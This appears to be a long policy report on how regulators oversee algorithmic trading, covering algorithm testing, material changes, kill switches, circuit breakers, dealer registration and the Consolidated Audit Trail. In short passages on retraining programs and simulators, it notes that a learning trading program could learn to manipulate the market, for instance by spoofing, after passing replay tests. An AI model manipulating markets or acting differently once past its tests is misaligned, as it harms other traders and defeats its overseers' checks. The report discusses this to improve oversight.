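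Regulation SCI does not cover brokers' algorithmic trading. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to more key market participants, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*). The regulation requires an exchange to have procedures for testing each change to its matching engine, but no equally specific American rule applies to a broker's router that sends the exchange millions of orders.

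### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The best recent evidence on how firms test their programs is an FCA review of ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, published in August 2025. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

The firms were strongest on releasing new programs. They introduced new programs gradually, in phases, and the better firms scrutinised small pilot trades closely. Many fully reviewed an established program before using it in a new market. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018.

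Simulation was more uneven. Some firms chose stressful periods from past data and quickly added new ones as they occurred. Others ran unsophisticated simulations or did not appear to consider a wide range of market conditions. Some firms tested without a formal written policy, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. Poor records make it hard for a supervisor or the firm's own compliance staff to establish which version of a program passed which test.

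Some firms also focused on whether a program worked properly and left most questions about market abuse to surveillance after the program started trading. That may be tolerable when a person designed the strategy and can explain it, but it is a poor approach to a program that could learn to manipulate the market, because its orders may mislead other traders before surveillance raises an alert.

Firms that used a supplier's algorithm relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not properly understand how the supplier had developed it. In *Testing and deployment*, the PRA expects all algorithms, including those from suppliers, to be tested before use and revalidated periodically afterwards.

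The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has dealt with a problem or will do so. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, says that two firms were asked for them. It also says the FCA had sent no further data requests since the review, but the reply came only about a month after the review. The review doesn't describe any tests that the FCA itself ran on the programs, so it is better evidence of how firms manage testing than of how their programs would behave in a crash.

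### Material changes and programs that retrain

A firm must test a program again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the program's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA's examples include new rules for setting prices, a new market, a different data supplier, changed risk limits and the retraining of a machine-learning component. For each material change, RTS 6 requires the firm to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

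Most firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. In the United States, exchanges also write their own reasonable criteria for what counts as material under Regulation SCI, and they report material changes to the SEC every quarter, according to the text in LegalFix's *Obligations related to systems changes; SCI review*.

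These rules work best for software that people change occasionally. A program that retrains every night changes about 250 times a year, and any of those changes "may" alter its behaviour. Treating each change as material would require testing and approval every night. But if the firm treats them all as minor, the program can drift far from the version the firm tested.

Suppose a program sells when a measure of volatility rises above 30, and the firm counts only changes of more than 2% as material enough to retest. Each night's retraining lowers the threshold by 1%. After 60 trading days the threshold is 16.4, so the program sells in much calmer markets, yet no single change has triggered a test. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can accumulate in this way. A sensible remedy is to compare each new version with the last one tested, not with the previous night's. If the firm retested once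 the total change reached 10%, the first retest would come on the eleventh night.

A neural network may have millions of internal settings, and the size of a change in them is a poor guide to how differently the program will trade. A firm could instead run the old and new versions on the same market data and compare their orders. The data should include crashes, because two versions that trade almost identically on ordinary days can trade very differently in a crash.

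Frequent retesting makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing a simulation by luck and a firm tries 20 unrelated ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping some market data out of both training and routine testing helps, but only until the firm has used that data several times as well.

Programs that learn after every trade, like the Q-learning programs described earlier, are the hardest to test because there is never a finished version. A firm can let such a program learn only in a test environment and release fixed versions, but the program then adapts more slowly. If the firm lets it learn while trading, the safeguards must include limits it cannot change. It is also harder to record who made each change, because the program changes itself. The most useful name to enter is probably that of the person who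 approved the training method.

### Explaining AI to supervisors

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA relies on their general duties. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that they should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It also expects national supervisors to check how a firm's yearly self-assessment deals with its use of AI.

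ESMA does not say how detailed the explanation must be. A firm can usually describe the data a neural network receives, the score it was trained to maximise, the limits on its orders and its behaviour in tests. The rule requires only a general understanding, so this is probably enough, even if nobody can explain why the network made a particular trade. This standard is much more lenient than the one Azzutti proposed for suspicious trades. But some firms may struggle to meet even this standard, since the FCA found compliance staff whose technical knowledge was too limited to challenge how programs traded.

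The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties at present. High-risk AI systems must meet strict obligations, including a conformity assessment, before they go on the market. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to review every year. A trading system may face disclosure requirements if its makers intend it to interact directly with people, which would probably include an assistant that discusses trades with a broker's customers. For a program that deals only with exchanges, the testing requirements come from RTS 6.

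### What a simulator cannot show

A simulator cannot fully show how other firms' programs will respond, which is the most serious limit on testing. Suppose a firm replays a recording of the order book from the first section, and its program buys the 200 shares on offer at $10.01. Nobody bought them in the recording, so in a crude replay they are still on offer a moment later. After 100 purchases, the program could appear to have bought 20,000 shares at that price, although real sellers would soon have raised their prices. A better simulator removes the shares and raises the price by an estimated amount, but the estimate may be badly wrong, as it was for the conventional method in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment.

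Simply replaying recorded market data is an especially poor test for spoofing, because the traders in the recording can't react to the program's false orders. A program that keeps learning could therefore show no sign of spoofing in the replay but learn to do it after deployment.

A firm can test its program against simulated traders that react to it, but it has to guess how real traders would behave. Competitors keep their code secret, and they may change it once they notice a new program in the market. Even a perfect model of today's market would not show what would happen if thirty firms released the same supplier's program next month.

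A shared simulation, in which many firms' actual programs traded with each other, would remove some of this guesswork. Firms would have to trust whoever ran it, because a rival could learn a lot from watching a program trade under controlled conditions, even without seeing its code. The results would also go out of date as firms changed their programs. And if every firm adjusted its program to do well in the same scenarios, the programs might become more alike, which could make a real crash worse.

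The American securities industry already runs a joint test every October, but it checks whether firms could keep trading after a disaster. More than 90 institutions took part in 2025, according to PostTrade 360's *SIFMA’s annual drill puts market infrastructure to the test*. They connected to markets from backup sites, and SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* reports that about 98% of test transactions succeeded.

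Exchanges separately ran simulated trading days alongside that test to meet Regulation SCI. SIFMA's *Reg SCI vs Industry Test 2026* (2026) describes the Regulation SCI exercise as "not an end-to-end industry integrated test", because each body tests its own backup systems. A successful order from a backup site shows that the connection works, but not whether many programs would start selling together.

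The Bank of England's Project Logos simulates a market of AI agents, which is closer to what testing lacks. To test the programs firms actually use, it would need those programs or good copies of them.

A regulator could give every firm the same scenario, ask what orders its program would place, and add them up, all without handling anyone's code. It could then adjust prices for the combined orders and ask again. The Bank of England ran a broadly similar exercise in 2023 and 2024, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which about 50 financial firms reported how they would act during a ten-day market shock. A version for trading programs would have to be automated, because programs that respond within milliseconds could react to each other thousands of times in the first minute.

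## Kill switches and trading halts

Some faulty programs will pass their tests and stay within their order limits, so someone must be able to stop them. A kill switch immediately cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, pauses everyone's trading in one security or across a whole market after a large price move. Someone must trace the trouble to a firm before a kill switch is useful, but a halt works even if nobody knows the cause.

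### Who can stop what

The last two rows of this table describe the American versions.

| Tool | Who triggers it | Signal | Speed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel-on-disconnect | The exchange's computer | The firm's connection drops | Usually seconds | The firm's orders on other exchanges |
| Firm's kill switch | The firm's staff or software | An alert, a loss or odd trading | Depends on how fast staff decide | Trading by everyone else |
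| Broker's block | The broker | A client breaches a limit or seems out of control | Automatic, or as fast as staff decide | The client's access through other brokers |
| Exchange's kill switch | The exchange, sometimes at the firm's request | A request, a suspension or duplicate orders | Depends on exchange staff | The firm's orders on other exchanges |
| Pause in one share | The exchange that lists the share | A price stuck at the edge of its permitted band | 15 seconds | Other shares and index futures |
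| Market-wide halt | All US exchanges together | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Seconds | Foreign markets and cryptocurrencies |

Cancel-on-disconnect relies on "heartbeats", short messages that a firm's computer and the exchange's computer send each other to confirm that the connection works. If the firm's heartbeats stop, the exchange cancels the firm's orders. This protects a market maker that loses its connection and can't withdraw its offers when news arrives. It doesn't stop a faulty program that stays connected, as Knight Capital's router did.

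None of these tools reverses a trade. Cancelling Knight's open orders would have done little on its own, because the router kept sending new ones. Blocking new orders as well would have stopped the losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought.

### What European rules require

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, including its clients' orders, at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the trading program, which would otherwise keep sending new orders to replace the cancelled ones.

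ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about Article 12, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and written procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them.

The trading software company CQG built a screen to meet the EU rule. According to CQG's *Emergency Controls*, users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. The screen then asks them to confirm, which delays the cancellation slightly but could prevent a mistake that takes much longer to fix, such as cancelling the wrong customer's orders.

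A kill switch also has to work when traffic is heavy. Suppose a firm has 50,000 open orders on an exchange that accepts 1,000 messages a second from each member. Cancelling the orders one by one would take 50 seconds, while a single mass-cancel message could remove them all. The yearly capacity test in RTS 6 therefore covers the kill function as well as the trading systems. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after it changes a kill switch's logic.

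Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does. This is sensible because the trader who runs a profitable program may be slow to accept that it is faulty. The firm also needs a policy on when to use the switch and a plan for managing the positions left behind. It must be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which may be difficult for a market maker that supplies many of the orders in a share.

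Firms that give clients direct electronic access must be able to stop a client's orders and suspend the client's access. Venues have similar duties under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, which the UK also kept. A venue must require its members to have their own kill switches, and must be able to cancel a member's orders itself in three situations:

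- the member asks, because a technical fault prevents it from deleting the orders;
- the order book contains duplicate orders sent in error;
- the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

A venue can suspend a member on its own initiative, so in practice it can stop a program it considers dangerous by suspending the member and then cancelling the member's orders. When Citigroup's system went into a loop in May 2021, Citigroup's staff stopped it eighteen minutes after the exchange noticed. Delays like that are the best argument for a switch outside the firm.

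### The American push after 2012

Knight's failure in August 2012 made kill switches a popular idea in Washington. At an SEC roundtable that October, exchanges and trading firms discussed a switch that would track each member's exposure and cut off any member whose exposure passed an agreed limit. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, raised the subject again with the heads of the exchanges in September 2013, after a fault had stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours. Nasdaq and other exchanges then introduced switches, but largely left members to decide whether to use them.

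The SEC did not follow this with a general rule requiring kill switches, and neither the Market Access Rule nor Regulation SCI uses the term. The Market Access Rule has a partly similar effect, because a broker that must reject orders above a credit limit needs a way to block a customer. But its text covers orders that have not yet reached the market and doesn't expressly require the broker to be able to cancel orders already there.

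The CFTC also leaves the details to exchanges, having dropped a more prescriptive proposal in 2020. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), the agency cited two existing tools with approval: CME's order cancellation system and ICE Futures US's automatic cancellation of open orders when a connection or heartbeat fails.

An exchange sees only part of a firm's exposure, which makes it hard to choose the exposure limit at which to cut the firm off. A firm that buys $30 million of a share on Nasdaq and sells $30 million of it on the New York Stock Exchange has no net position, but each exchange sees an exposure of $30 million. With limits of $25 million, both exchanges would cut off a firm that was in no danger. Raising the limits to $50 million would avoid this, but it would also let an out-of-control program build up $50 million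 on each of a dozen exchanges.

### Why staff hesitate to press the switch

Suppose a market maker holds a basket of shares worth $10 million and has hedged it by selling $10 million of index futures. If prices fall 2%, it loses $200,000 on the shares and gains $200,000 on the futures. Its programs are now reducing both positions at the same rate, selling shares and buying back futures.

An alert sounds, and someone at a market maker presses a switch that stops only the firm's share orders. Its futures program, which trades on a different exchange, keeps running and buys back another $6 million of futures before anyone notices. The firm still holds $10 million of shares, but only $4 million of futures now hedge those shares.

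| What happens | Shares held | Futures sold | Unhedged amount | Result of a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs stop at once | $10 million | $10 million | None | $0 |
| Only the share orders stop | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | −$120,000 |
| Both stop while the hedge is incomplete | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million | −$60,000 |

A loss of $120,000 would wipe out the earnings from 30,000 of the $4 round trips in the first section's example. A 2% rise would instead earn the firm the same amount, so the switch has turned a hedged position into an unintended bet on the share price. The firm cannot sell the shares until someone switches the program back on.

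A false alarm also has more certain costs, such as lost business and the expense of rebuilding the hedge. Suppose these come to $150,000, and leaving a faulty program running for another ten minutes would cost $5 million. Pressing the switch then makes sense whenever the chance of a real fault is above 3%. Most shutdowns under this rule would be false alarms, but the firm would still save money overall.

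Staff may hesitate to stop a program because a trader who stops a healthy one has to explain a visible loss, while one who waits can say that the evidence was unclear. The delay can be expensive even when the trader knows what is wrong. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who had entered a mistaken basket order took three and a half minutes after discovering the error to cancel what was left of it. At that morning's average pace of selling, the firm would have sold about $350 million of shares in the meantime.

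Automatic switches remove the hesitation but can all activate at once. If ten market makers each have a switch that activates after a certain loss, one sharp fall in prices could shut down all ten and leave the market without buyers. ESMA's 2017 answer therefore recommends "adequate and gradual procedures", such as cancelling one program's orders before cancelling any others. But gradual withdrawal is a poor response to a runaway program, so a firm needs to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of emergency.

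### Price bands for single shares

American exchanges use Limit Up-Limit Down, introduced in 2013, to stop extreme trades in individual shares. It calculates each share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it. For shares priced above $3, the band is normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. It is wider for cheaper shares, and for some shares near the close.

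If a large company's share has averaged $10 over the last five minutes, nobody may trade it below $9.50 or above $10.50. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $9.50, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take the offers at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share on every American venue for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. These price limits would have prevented many of the absurd prices of the 2010 Flash Crash, when some shares traded for a penny.

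The price band moves with the average price, so it catches sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that loses 1% every minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it never reaches a 5% band, even though it loses a third of its value in 40 minutes. This design is mostly sensible, because a steady fall gives buyers time to respond and is more likely to reflect real news.

The bands faced a hard test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China sent the S&P 500 down about 5% soon after the open. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. One large fund that held the S&P 500's shares briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index had fallen far less. Many of the underlying shares were paused or had not yet opened, so market makers could not value the funds or hedge a purchase. A pause in one security could therefore make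 trading worse in another.

Exchanges afterwards changed how they set the day's first price band when a share opens without a trade, and other venues must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a paused share. Exchanges also improved the reopening auctions. If an auction would produce a price too far from a reference price, the exchange now extends the auction and widens the permitted range.

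In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange used this design when they reopened funds after market-wide halts, but Nasdaq did not. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that funds reopened under the newer design were less likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, so the design may not explain all of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted it.

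RTS 7 requires each EU venue to have its own mechanism for managing volatility, but there is no EU-wide equivalent of the American market-wide halt. Venues must publish their policies but may keep the exact parameters secret. Secrecy makes it harder for traders to rush to sell just before a halt, but also for honest firms to plan for one.

### The 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds for the next day are:

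| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day. During a halt, all US trading in shares and share options stops, and CME also stops trading index futures.

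American regulators and exchanges reached these numbers largely by trial and error. The first thresholds, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, equalled falls of 12% and 19% in the Dow Jones index at the time. But they were set in points, so as share prices rose, they represented smaller percentage falls. Even after the exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, trading stopped that October when the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow quickly fell to the second threshold and the market closed for the day.

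SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low and found little sign that buyers had been running out. The exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. The Dow fell about 9% during the Flash Crash, which was not enough to halt trading, so rules adopted in 2012 replaced those thresholds with the present ones.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide halts were not used until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading firms and banks, studied what happened:

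| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at its lowest | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 option series. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices were unusually volatile beforehand and settled quickly afterwards.

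The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. The evidence is weaker for the calming effect than for the lack of harm. Prices are often unsettled in the first minutes of a bad day and steadier later, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt.

Coordination was weakest between the share and futures markets. CME did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts traded. As in the example above, a market maker could change its futures position during that minute but not its share position. Options exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the official record after the halts began.

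Index futures could fall no more than 5% overnight. On three of the four days they reached that limit before shares opened, so traders could no longer use them to judge how much further prices might fall. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also now reopens index futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current price. The SEC made the market-wide rules permanent in 2022 without changing the thresholds.

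### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both halts occurred that day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. Each time, the index fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the system on the night of 7 January.

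The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably the worst feature of the design. Once the index was down 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had good reason to sell at once. The American halt of October 1997 had the same flaw, because the thresholds were close together and the second one closed the market. Under the present American rules, the index must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger a second, which lasts only 15 minutes.

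In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and likewise concluded that the halts had failed. Still, China's halts do not show that every halt causes selling. The currency was weakening, economic news was poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices would probably have fallen that week anyway.

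### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

Economists suspect that a trading halt can draw prices towards the level that triggers it, which they call the "magnet effect". In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) explained that this could happen because traders who fear being unable to sell later sell now, even if they would have preferred to wait, which makes prices more volatile. He also found that when a halt closes both a main market and a smaller linked one, some traders switch to the smaller market, which moves both liquidity and volatility there.

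Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a fuller model and compared a market with a halt to an otherwise identical market without one. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an investor holds $300 of shares, bought with $100 of savings and a $200 loan. In an open market, the investor can sell gradually as prices fall and repay some of the loan.
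2. During a halt the investor can't sell. If bad news arrives and prices reopen much lower, the savings could be gone.
3. As a halt becomes likely, the investor therefore sells some shares in advance.
4. The buyers also risk being locked in, so they demand a lower price.
5. The lower price brings the halt nearer, which gives other investors the same reason to sell.

The researchers then tested the model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely than rises of similar size, and trading increased. Volatility also grew faster closer to the threshold, as the model predicted.

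This pattern fits the magnet effect, but markets also tend to become more volatile after large falls for other reasons. The two explanations are hard to separate because a market near its 7% threshold has just fallen a long way. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar falls before and after 3:25 p.m., when the 7% threshold stops applying, but there are few to compare. By the Working Group's count, the S&P 500 fell at least 6% on only five days between the introduction of the single-share bands and early 2021, all in March 2020.

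The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell no further than 6.07% on 11 March 2020, and that after each of the four halts it kept falling but didn't reach 13%. The first point is fair but concerns a single day. The second is weak because the theory is about how quickly prices approach a threshold, not whether they stay there. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after prices had dropped overnight, so there was little trading in which to study the approach.

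WFE, the global association of exchanges, has better evidence against the magnet effect because it studied the minutes just before the halts, when the theory predicts a rush to trade. Using detailed trading data from the same month, it found that traders held back from aggressive trading in those minutes. After trading resumed, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Like the Working Group, WFE represents an industry that runs these systems.

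Price limits, which let a share keep trading but not beyond a certain price, may work differently from halts. Most mainland Chinese shares have a daily limit of 10%. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that these limits calmed trading, but describes the earlier evidence as mixed. When a share reaches its limit, sellers can still sell if a buyer appears, so they have somewhat less reason to panic beforehand.

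Halts can also be justified in theory. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling share market to a bank run, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell. Stopping everyone at once could break that cycle. But if investors expect a halt, they can start a run by rushing to sell before it begins. Which effect is stronger will depend on how long the halt lasts and how close its trigger is to the fall on an ordinary bad day.

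*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports Chen's advice to set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile and to look for direct signs of breakdown as well as falling prices. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the S&P 500 neared its threshold in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have coped without the halts. A trigger based on vanishing buy orders would target the real problem more closely. But it would also be easier to set off, by accident or on purpose, because a market maker can withdraw its orders for free, while pushing down the whole S&P 500 is very expensive.

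### South Korea's halts for programs only

South Korea also has a "sidecar", which suspends program-trading orders in one direction for five minutes when share-index futures move sharply. For the main KOSPI market, the trigger is a 5% move that lasts a minute. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that individual investors' ordinary orders and all futures trading continue. The pause is meant to keep program trading from passing a fall in futures on to shares.

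By late September 2026, the Korean exchange had triggered sidecars on KOSPI 49 times that year, compared with 26 times in 2008 (Im, *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, 2026). On two consecutive days in late July, shares kept falling after a sidecar until a market-wide halt followed. On 6 November, the market-wide halt came first. The exchange stopped all KOSPI trading at 9:03 a.m. after a fall of more than 8%, its tenth circuit breaker of the year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026), then imposed a sidecar at 9:34, soon after trading resumed (Xinhua, *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs*, 2026).

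Critics cited by Lee say that orders pile up during the five minutes and that traders rush to act before the suspension begins. The number of sidecars and the later falls don't prove that sidecars made matters worse, because a very volatile year would produce both. The figures do suggest that the 5% trigger is too tight for the market's current volatility. Suspending only program trading also looks less sensible than it did when Korea introduced sidecars in 1996, because many of the buyers in a falling market are now programs too. A sidecar imposed after a fall suspends only programs' sell orders, but a market maker that cannot sell is unlikely to keep buying.

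The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999. Hong Kong uses a milder tool. When a major share moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a price band for the next five minutes. Investors can therefore still trade and see whether buyers are returning.

### Trading without halts

The American protections were designed for a daytime market. The market-wide thresholds apply only from 9:30 a.m., and the usual single-share bands cover the same regular session. Five exchanges, led by Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, are due to extend share trading to 23 hours a day on weekdays from 6 December 2026, according to The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026). In May, Clancy's *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* (2026) still listed circuit breakers among the unresolved questions.

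The New York Stock Exchange plans a 20% price limit for its session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026)). Wide limits make some sense at night, when few people are trading and small orders can move prices a long way. But CME's overnight limit on index futures is only 7%. If bad news pushed futures down to that limit, shares could keep falling while market makers were unable to sell more futures as a hedge. Some would probably stop buying shares, just when the market had the fewest other buyers.

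Cryptocurrency markets never close, and Aldridge and colleagues note that they largely lack circuit breakers. In the crash of 10 October 2025, all three coins in their study had their worst hour in almost two years of data at the same time. Ethereum Classic fell by about 28%. The same fall in a large American share would have triggered roughly six pauses, lasting at least half an hour in total, if each new price band had started at the edge of the last. The pauses might have drawn in buyers or only delayed the fall.

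Copying the American system of trading halts would be difficult in crypto markets. A coin trades on many venues in different countries, so if one stopped trading, sellers could move to the others. Some trading takes place through automated market makers, which may have no operator able to pause them. Crypto markets also have no daily close from which to measure a fall.

Borrowing also complicates trading halts. Many crypto venues lend to traders and automatically sell the traders' coins if prices fall too far. Those forced sales can deepen a crash, which is a reason to pause them. But if a venue stopped trading while prices kept falling elsewhere, it could not sell the coins in time to recover its loans, and the venue itself could fail. A workable halt would therefore need rules for loans as well as for trading, agreed by enough venues to keep traders from selling elsewhere.

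## Registration, audit trails and access to source code

To investigate a trading program, a regulator needs to know who runs it, what orders it sent and how it generated them. Registration identifies the firm. An audit trail records every order, change, cancellation and trade, so regulators can reconstruct events. The source code, the instructions the program's developers wrote, may show how the program generated its orders, but American regulators have never had routine access to it.

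### How a firm can avoid registering as a dealer

Dealers in American securities must register with the SEC, hold enough capital to absorb losses, keep prescribed records and allow inspections. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, but excludes people who do so outside "a regular business". Lawyers call these people traders. A dentist who buys shares to save for retirement is clearly a trader, but the status of a principal trading firm that buys and sells all day without customers is much less clear.

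Suppose firms A and B both offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01. Firm A has registered because it is a member of the exchange, and exchanges may admit only registered brokers and dealers. Firm B sends its orders through Firm A's connection. If the law treats Firm B as a trader, it need not register, even though other investors rely on its prices just as much. The Market Access Rule requires Firm A to check Firm B's orders, but the SEC does not set capital requirements for Firm B or routinely inspect its systems.

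The SEC has a way to identify Firm B. Anyone whose trades reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must file a form and receive an identification number, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Firm B must give this number to its brokers so that the SEC can collect its trades from all of them, but it does not have to meet a capital requirement as a result of having the number.

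In February 2024 the SEC tried to bring firms like B under dealer regulation. Its new rule would have treated a firm as a dealer if it regularly supplied liquidity in either of two ways:

- by regularly offering both to buy and to sell the same security at or near the best prices;
- by earning its revenue mainly from spreads or from payments that venues make to firms that supply liquidity.

The rule exempted firms with less than $50 million in assets, and the SEC expected it to affect up to 43 firms. The SEC argued that firms acting as dealers should follow the rules for dealers. Hedge funds and cryptocurrency groups objected that the definition would cover investors who never intended to make markets, because it depended on the effect of their trading.

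Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal district court in northern Texas, vacated the rule on 21 November 2024. He held that the dealers Congress had in mind in 1934 did business with customers, and that the SEC had removed the distinction between dealers and traders. The SEC appealed but dropped the appeal in February 2025.

The court ruled on what the statute means, not on whether more oversight would be useful. Other courts have read the statute differently. In *SEC v. Almagarby*, decided in February 2024, the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a man who converted companies' debt into shares and sold them was a dealer, although he had no customers. A firm like B may therefore get a different answer in Atlanta than in Texas, and only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question nationally.

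### Registered firms outside FINRA

A registered dealer must normally join FINRA, which oversees brokers wherever they trade, unless it trades only on exchanges it belongs to. Until 2023, the SEC's Rule 15b9-1 also exempted exchange members that carried no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. Income from trading for the firm's own account through another registered dealer did not count towards the $1,000, so a principal trading firm could earn $40 million a year this way and stay out of FINRA. The SEC found 64 registered firms outside FINRA in April 2023.

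The SEC removed the $1,000 exemption in August 2023 and gave firms until 6 September 2024 to comply. An exchange member outside FINRA may now trade beyond the exchanges it belongs to only in narrow cases, such as when an exchange sends its order to another exchange that has a better price. Unlike the dealer rule, this change took effect. Some firms can still stay outside FINRA because the statute exempts those that trade only on exchanges where they are members. In a June letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) noted that neither it nor any single exchange has authority over every firm that reports to the national audit trail.

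MiFID II covers more firms because it can apply to firms without customers. A European firm that trades only its own money needs authorisation if it is a member of an exchange, makes markets or uses a high-frequency technique. Any authorised firm that trades algorithmically must also notify its own national regulator and the regulator of each venue where it does so. Those regulators can ask for a description of its strategies, the limits on its programs and the details of its tests.

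### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders in American shares and share options. Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life. For the pension fund in the first section, which wanted 50,000 shares, part of the record might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker receives the parent order for 50,000 shares | Broker |
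| 10:00:02.100 | Broker sends a child order for 200 shares to an exchange | Broker |
| 10:00:02.101 | Exchange receives the child order | Exchange |
| 10:00:04.500 | 150 shares trade | Exchange |
| 10:00:05.200 | The broker's program cancels the other 50 | Broker and exchange |

Each report contains identifiers that match it to related reports. The FINRA subsidiary that operates the database uses these identifiers to join the reports into one history, a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain". A separate customer number links a customer's orders at different brokers. This is useful against a spoofer who places the real order through one broker and the false orders through another, because neither broker sees the whole scheme.

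The SEC also uses an older system, electronic blue sheets, through which brokers send details of trades on request. It covers only completed trades, so for the spoofer in the earlier example it would show a purchase of 200 shares but not the cancelled orders for 5,000.

### Why regulators wanted a single record

At the time of the Flash Crash in May 2010, FINRA's audit trail covered only its own members' orders and did not directly collect activity on exchanges. It also left out options and the orders of exchange market makers. Exchanges kept separate records in different formats. SEC staff could not use these records to reconstruct the order books accurately or completely, so they could not establish exactly who had withdrawn their offers to buy shares as prices fell.

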